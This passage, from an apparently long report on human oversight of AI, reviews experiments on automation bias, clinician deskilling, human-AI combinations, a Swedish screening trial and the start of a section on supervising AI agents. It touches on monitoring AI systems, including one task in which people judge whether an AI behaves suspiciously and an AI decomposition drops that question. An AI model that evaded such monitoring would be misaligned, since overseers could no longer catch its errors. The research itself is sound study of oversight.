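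A small adjustment can't replace a full override, though. A limit of two points on a 20-point scale would have prevented the Allegheny workers from correcting a score that was 12 points too low. It would also have limited the damage if they had been as poor at overriding as most of the bail judges. Many decisions, such as whether to detain someone, don't allow small adjustments at all.

An agency might also present this limited control as real oversight, which would create the false sense of security that Green criticises. The agency would still need another way to catch large errors, such as letting workers reject a score completely when the records contradict it.

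### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals correct an AI as readily as they correct a colleague. In their randomised experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one piece of student work with five answers, already marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too generous. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked them to give their own.

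| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade: colleague | Average distance from the fair grade: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too generous | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. The difference was 0.20 points (14 percent) before adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location, and an estimated 0.30 points (22 percent) after. For generous grades, the difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size in either direction.

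Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh AI grades because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. This explanation is uncertain. Teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade, so they may have been justifying that grade. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers on average rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both situations, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that teachers deferred to the AI because they respected it more.

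The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are less certain, but there was no sign that being good with technology made someone a better overseer. On average, teachers said they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all, but their stated attitudes, like the trust questionnaires described earlier, were a poor guide to what they did.

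The experiment measured willingness to correct an error more than the ability to find one, because the marked answers made the fair grade almost obvious. In a real classroom, errors would be harder to spot, and teachers would have more at stake than the survey's half-euro donation to charity.

The label accounts for only a small part of the problem. A teacher who left the harsh grade at 5 would have been 3 points from the fair grade, and even those who thought it came from a colleague were still 1.39 points away on average. Hiding that an AI had graded the work would remove at most 0.3 points of the error. Asking teachers to decide on a grade before they see the proposed one might remove more, but this experiment did not test that.

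## Doctors checking faulty AI: mammograms and heart sounds

Doctors who check an AI's reading of a scan or a heartbeat have a harder job than the Greek teachers, who could work out the fair grade almost immediately. The right answer is often uncertain, and a mistake can harm a patient. Researchers have tested how well doctors check AI readings by deliberately giving them wrong advice. Some have also tested whether it helps to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

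### Errors of omission and commission

Automation can lead people into two kinds of error. An *error of omission* is failing to notice a problem because the automation didn't report it. An *error of commission* is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid misses events or gives wrong instructions, in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator steered with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers warned these students that the aid was fallible and assured them that the gauges and the map were always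 right.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it overlooked, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its wrong instructions, even though the instruments contradicted them.

The aid was still useful overall. The averages below come from Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, except for the 6.0, which is the unaided students' total minus the other two rows.

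| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | About 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled well and about six fewer on the other 12. At the same rates, the gains and losses would have been equal if the aid had failed on about one event in five.

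On average, the students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Trained pilots made errors of commission too. In another simulation that Aviation Today describes, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

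Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" next to each instruction made a measurable difference. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid overlooked.

This modestly supports the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. It is less encouraging about the Act's two-person check on biometric matches, but the comparison is loose because Skitka's second crew member also had to solve multiplication problems, and the Act requires two people to verify each match separately.

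### Radiologists with a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for errors of commission among 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

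| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of these cases wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was more alarming than the image justified, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests.

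These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than AI systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* points out that the researchers also didn't compare the radiologists with people reading without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to classify even without AI.

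In an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers fixed their eyes on these cancers less often and for less time. The study was small, and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that readers search less carefully where the AI has marked nothing.

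Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on brain scans. When scans had a false AI finding, inexperienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without AI. Thirty readings per group are too few to establish that experts are immune to false AI findings.

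Doctors can also read an image correctly and still let the AI influence how they manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) simulated breast-imaging decisions by doctors in training. When the trainees chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4 percent of cases. Scoring only their image readings would have missed these changes.

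Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Over-reliance on AI may therefore partly reflect how people ordinarily respond to advice when they are unsure.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing began as a way to reduce doctors' diagnostic errors. It uses checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and questions about alternatives to make doctors stop and reason before deciding. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI recommendations in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argued that people seldom weigh each recommendation and its explanation, and instead rely on a general view of the system's competence.

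In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants worked without it, and others saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The rest used one of three forms of cognitive forcing:

- They answered before they saw the suggestion, and could then change their answer.
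- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| How people saw the AI's suggestion | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 42% | 49% |
| At once, with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| With cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who chose the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice from 64 to 48 percent, with no significant difference among its three forms. But people did much better on these questions without AI, so cognitive forcing reversed less than half of the drop in performance that the AI caused.

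It also barely changed overall accuracy. Since people caught more of the AI's errors, they must have rejected more of its correct suggestions. The averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 percent to 67 percent.

People found the systems with cognitive forcing more complex. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from them, so a hospital that introduces such a procedure might see the most benefit among the staff who need it least.

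### Heart sounds and an AI that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested cognitive forcing with 48 doctors and final-year medical students. Each participant listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw each one on screen as two kinds of graph, and classified it as normal or abnormal (a murmur, for example). An AI system also gave a classification for every recording.

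The participants first read that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited its recommendations so that, over four blocks of ten recordings, it was right on nine, then six, then five, then none. In the last block, the graphs also came from a different recording than the sound, as another clue that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could listen again before giving a final answer. Their first answers also showed how well people did without help.

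Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81.45 percent in the first block to 58.33 percent in the last. The accuracy of first answers, given without the AI, did not decline significantly, so harder recordings and tiredness are poor explanations for the fall.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: a person with AI should beat the AI alone, or at least do no worse than a person alone. In the first block, people with the AI met only the second standard, because they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three, they met only the first. They did better than the AI, so they caught some of its errors, but they did worse than the participants who had not yet seen its advice.

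People were almost certain to be less accurate in the last block than they were unaided, because the AI was wrong every time and following it could never correct a mistake. Their 58.33 percent accuracy is the share of its recommendations that they rejected. The second and third blocks are a fairer test, because an AI that is right half the time or a little more can still correct some errors, but people would have done better without it in those blocks too.

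Across all four blocks, people who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's recommendation were about as accurate as those who saw it first. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52.08 percent of the time, compared with 64.58 percent for the other group, but accuracy varied a great deal from person to person. A simple test using the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09 for this gap alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this form of cognitive forcing brought no large benefit, but weak evidence that it did harm.

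The contrast with the meals may arise because the AI was easier to check there. Its mistakes were failures to recognise an ingredient that was visible in the picture. Someone who has already listened carefully for a faint heart murmur and disagrees with the AI has little new to listen for. Cognitive forcing leads people to form their own opinion, but they still have to decide whether to believe it or the AI's.

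### Confidence, trust and disagreement

Only 12.5 percent of the participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and when the researchers asked directly about changes in it, 37.5 percent said they had noticed the decline. Everyone rejected at least some wrong advice, so many participants evidently disagreed with the AI on particular recordings without concluding that it was failing.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves instead. Those who judged first became less confident in their own first answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence was significantly lower by the third block, while trust in the AI was not significantly lower until the fourth.

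There is good evidence that participants lost confidence, but weaker evidence that their confidence fell faster than their trust. Across both groups, confidence in the final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants rated confidence after every recording but trust only after every fifth, and trust ratings varied more from person to person. An equal fall in both would therefore have reached statistical significance sooner for confidence.

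Self-doubt was also reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80 percent of recordings and believes the AI is right about 96 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, she can expect the AI to be right about six times in seven when they disagree. Deferring to it is sensible until she has evidence that it has changed.

Her disagreements with the AI do give her such evidence. If the AI were 96 percent accurate, she should expect to disagree with it about twice in ten recordings. With the AI in the experiment, she would disagree about 2.6 times in the first block, 4.4 in the second, five in the third and eight in the last. She could tell from the count that something had gone wrong, but not whether she or the AI was at fault. Because the AI was advertised as 96 percent accurate, she would have reason to suspect her own judgment.

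A hospital could keep this count better than a doctor can. If disagreements doubled for most doctors in the same month, a safety officer would have good reason to suspect the AI and could test it on cases with known answers. This would be a form of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Sánchez proposes that researchers evaluate rates of disagreement and override as safety indicators. But the count only works if doctors record an opinion before they see the AI's, so judging first could be useful even if it doesn't improve individual decisions.

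The experiment has several other limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although adjusting for work experience did not change the results. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so the researchers can't rule out order effects. The AI's accuracy also fell to zero within 40 recordings, much more abruptly than with many real faults. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, but a doctor seeing a real patient could also check the AI against symptoms, vital signs and other information.

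The mismatch between sound and image makes the last block especially hard to interpret, because the AI was also always wrong there and the two effects can't be separated. The mismatch probably didn't make the recordings much harder to classify, since people's first answers stayed about as accurate with the same display, but it may have changed how they responded to the AI.

### Training and warning lights

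Trials have also found that doctors do worse when a chatbot gives them wrong advice. In one, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to receive suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received suggestions without errors.

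The course therefore did not make the doctors immune to faulty AI advice. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. Skitka's results with students suggest that training on this specific problem can reduce errors of commission but not eliminate them.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 doctors trained in AI to two groups. Both groups worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three cases the advice contained serious errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers based the rating on the average from three AI models of different families.

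Doctors with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or substantial. The signals may have worked because they showed doctors which cases deserved more attention, whereas judging first makes people work equally hard on every case. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped.

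The result is promising, but the researchers had planted the errors. Other AI models may spot a planted error more easily than one they would all make. If several models shared a mistake, the light could be green for bad advice, much as the chart on the *Royal Majesty* confirmed a wrong map.

### Colonoscopies without AI

A doctor can override bad advice only if she still has the skill to recognise it. A study of colonoscopies provides some of the first direct evidence in medicine of the skill loss that Bainbridge predicted.

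During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after.

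Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including patients' age and sex.

The fall is large enough to take seriously, but it may have causes other than lost skill. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. Busier doctors may have had less time for each patient. The increase also implies that doctors used AI on more than half of the patients in the second period, and nobody assigned those patients at random. If doctors tended to use AI for patients who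 seemed more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would fall even if the doctors' skill stayed the same.

According to The Hospitalist, the patients also differed between the two periods, and the size of the fall varied greatly between centres. It also reports that, among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Averaged over all patients examined without AI, that is about 6.3 advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. The apparent decline may therefore mostly concern less dangerous growths, although the numbers are too small to rule out a change in the dangerous ones.

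Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have grown used to waiting for a marker on the screen and searched less actively when none appeared, as the mammogram readers seem to have done. That habit could disappear within days of a reminder, while a lost skill would need retraining. Three months of data on detection rates can't show which happened.

How much this matters in practice also depends on how often doctors work without AI. In one randomised trial cited by Sánchez, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. A clinic that always uses AI might therefore gain much more than it loses. A clinic that uses it for half its patients would have to weigh the gain for those patients against any loss for the rest. Every clinic also needs doctors who can manage when the system fails.

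A better study would compare doctors who have used AI with similar doctors who haven't, at the same time and with neither group using it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call the difference the *skilling effect*:

skilling effect = results without AI after using it until now − results without AI after never using it

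In an invented example, the adenoma detection rate of doctors who used AI for three months drops from 28 to 22 percent when they work without it. Over the same period, the rate for doctors who never had AI drops from 28 to 26 percent because fewer of that season's patients have adenomas. The skilling effect is then 22 minus 26, or −4 percentage points. Comparing only the first group's rates before and after would give −6.

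Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to start and stop using the AI at different times, with some using it throughout and others never. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision aids and found that only 51 dealt at all with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Most of the others could measure whether an aid helped during the trial, but not what its users could still do after the researchers took it away.

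## People with AI, people alone and AI alone: pooled experiments and a breast-screening trial

A trial in which doctors do better with an AI system than without it doesn't show that the doctors are needed, because the system might do even better by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, therefore distinguish two standards. *Human augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than a person alone. *Human–AI synergy* means that the two together do better than either would alone. This is the strict standard Schemmer and colleagues set for appropriate reliance. The driver with the navigation app achieved augmentation but not synergy.

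Where the law requires a person to decide, augmentation may be all that matters. But if an organisation could let the system decide alone, keeping a person in the loop makes decisions more accurate only if there is synergy.

### The state of the evidence in 2024

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They accepted only those that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons.

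The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a g of 0.64 means a gain of 6.4 points.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
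| With AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI thus helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 2.3 points on the 10-point scale. The gain over people alone may be overstated, because tests suggested that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published. There was no sign of this bias in the comparison with the better of the two. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages don't reliably predict the result in any one workplace.

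Combining people with AI worked better in creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than in decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative tasks people can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person then chose. Only 34 comparisons covered creative tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant.

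### Who was better alone

The largest contrast in the table is between experiments in which people did better alone than the AI and those in which the AI did better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

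If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, someone who always knew whether to believe their own answer or the AI's would have scored about 88 percent on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds. That is roughly 15 points above what the better of the two scored alone. People achieved most of that gain on the birds, but on the reviews they lost four points by overriding the AI at the wrong times. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

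As an AI becomes better at a task than the people who check it, the task would therefore tend to move from the group with gains to the group with losses. The experiments all appeared by mid-2023, and AI has since become much more capable.

Even so, Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may be worth having if they prevent rare errors with terrible consequences.

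### What later work has changed

Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), and argue that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, gave participants no practice and never told them the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

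When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the average g for synergy was −0.31. When they received both, it was +0.30, although plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. People who learn the outcome can discover which explanations tend to go with wrong answers. But no experiment in the set assigned feedback at random, and only 24 comparisons combined it with explanations, so other features of those experiments could account for the difference.

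The reanalysis suggests that the loss found in 2024 may not be inevitable, but it doesn't show that feedback would remove it. Many workplaces also can't supply feedback quickly.

Evidence from medicine mostly agrees with the 2024 averages. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not clearly show even augmentation.

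### Asking people when the AI is unsure

Perhaps people should answer only the questions on which they are likely to beat the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,886 questions on general knowledge, science, long texts and deception. More than 420 people recruited online and the model GPT-5-mini answered them.

On the main test set, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority of the people who answered each question was right 49.9 percent of the time. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so always choosing the correct answer between the two would have raised accuracy to about 78 percent. The best rule the researchers tried, which compared the AI's confidence with the people's, reached 69.3 percent. The AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception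 questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers then took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The AI alone scored 37.7 percent, so people with AI led by about one question out of the 122 tested. People improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong.

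The help therefore did little in the cases where an overseer is most needed, although it did not make people perform worse there, as wrong advice did in the experiment with meals. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

In another version, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and passed those it was unsure of, about a fifth of the total, to people. The gains were not concentrated on questions the AI had got right. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people not seeing the AI's answers, but they also describe showing people its proposed answers to the smaller questions, so it is unclear whether hiding the answers made the difference.

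The effect of splitting also varied widely. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and lowered it by 41.7 points on a set of difficult science questions. These swings are large, but the eight sets averaged only about 15 questions each. Splitting made no difference on deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and left out the question of the AI's behavior.

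The participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more errors, especially in science. The study was also far too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points. But its best result depended on leaving at least 93 percent of the final answers to the AI.

### When explanations help

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues suggests why. They asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

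In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported experiments in which people had to find the exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In some versions the AI highlighted its route. In difficult mazes, the highlighting reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, because checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes it made little difference, since people could solve them quickly themselves.

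So an explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. If a maze takes a minute to solve but a highlighted route takes five seconds to check, a person in a hurry may well check the route even if they wouldn't solve the maze. Highlighted words in a hotel review show what influenced the program, but they don't make its answer easier to check in the same way. A reader who can't tell a fake review from a real one probably can't tell whether those words are signs of a fake either.

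Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The AI's suggestions helped when they pointed people to something specific to look for in a long text, but did harm in tedious tasks when people used them to avoid checking.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in south-west Sweden used AI to decide which mammograms needed both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to standard double reading. (Sixteen radiologists did the readings, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.)

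Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, a report on the first 80,000 women. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7 percent of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists turned the marks on only after reading the image without them.

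The results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). *Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

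| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and called back almost the same number of healthy women for tests. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, which is within that limit, but the trial did not show that using AI reduces interval cancers.

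Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap, but if the gap is real, most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives, or it could mean treating women for growths that would never have harmed them.

Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance on this. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and both groups had the same number of the lowest-grade growths confined to the milk ducts. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

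### Why dividing the work may succeed

A person who reviews every answer from an AI has to work out which answers are wrong, and most of the experiments above suggest that people do this badly. The Swedish radiologists had an easier job in this respect because they still read the images themselves, as they had before the trial, while the AI mainly selected the images for which a second reader would be most useful.

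The AI was good at selecting examinations for a second reading. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10, and one in about 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. The examinations that two radiologists read contained 85 percent of all the cancers found in the AI group. When the AI gave a low score to an examination that showed a cancer, only one radiologist read it, but that radiologist could still find the cancer. In most of the experiments with wrong advice, by contrast, the person had to accept or reject an answer that already contained the AI's error.

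Lång and colleagues also wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew cancer was likely, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was unlikely. This approach deliberately uses the bias that other designers try to prevent. The risk is that a radiologist who sees a low score may search less carefully. If that happened in the trial, it did not increase interval cancers enough to outweigh the benefits.

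The radiologists also used their own judgment. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but among the first 80,000 women they recalled only 189 of these 490 (39 percent). Of those recalled, 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls in the AI group by 35 percent. At that stage nobody could know whether any of the 301 had a cancer that would appear later.

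MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the division of readings as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. It is good evidence that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it, but it can't show synergy because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. The radiologists were mostly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow once people see the system as safe.

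Similar arrangements elsewhere have reduced workload more consistently than they have increased cancer detection. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* covered more than a million examinations and found almost the same detection rate with AI as with ordinary double reading. Using AI to sort examinations cut initial readings by 44 to 70 percent and recalls by an average of 11 percent. Among the studies that used AI this way, MASAI was the only clear outlier in cancer detection.

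Using AI as an independent reader had much more varied effects, from a 20 percent fall in recalls to a 90 percent rise. The outcome depended partly on what happened when the AI and the radiologist disagreed. For example, if either can trigger a recall alone, every false alarm from the AI brings a healthy woman back, whereas in a joint review radiologists can dismiss it.

England began its own trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With more than six times as many women as Sweden's MASAI trial, it could detect differences in interval cancers that MASAI was too small to establish.

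## Analysts working with AI agents: the 2026 randomised trial

The Swedish radiologists read the mammograms themselves and used AI to decide which ones needed a second reader. Many people now have AI do most of the work while a person supervises. In October 2026, three researchers published a randomised trial of how this affects professional judgment.

### From user to supervisor

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. If a manager asks why sales fell, a chatbot can suggest how to find out, while an agent can open the sales files, write a program to analyse them, run it, fix the errors and draft the report.

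The manager now has to decide whether to allow each action, whether the steps make sense and whether to believe the report. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that users of agents have to pursue their own goal while overseeing the system.

A setting can determine whether a user is in or on the loop. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user's approval before each action, which puts the user in the loop. A user who turns on automatic approval is on the loop instead and has to interrupt the agent to stop it.

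But approval requests concern actions, such as running a command or changing a file. An analysis also depends on choices that may never appear in a request, such as what to measure and which cases to include. The October trial tested who makes those choices.

### Five decisions and five coin flips

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

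The analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour. The task included five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences |
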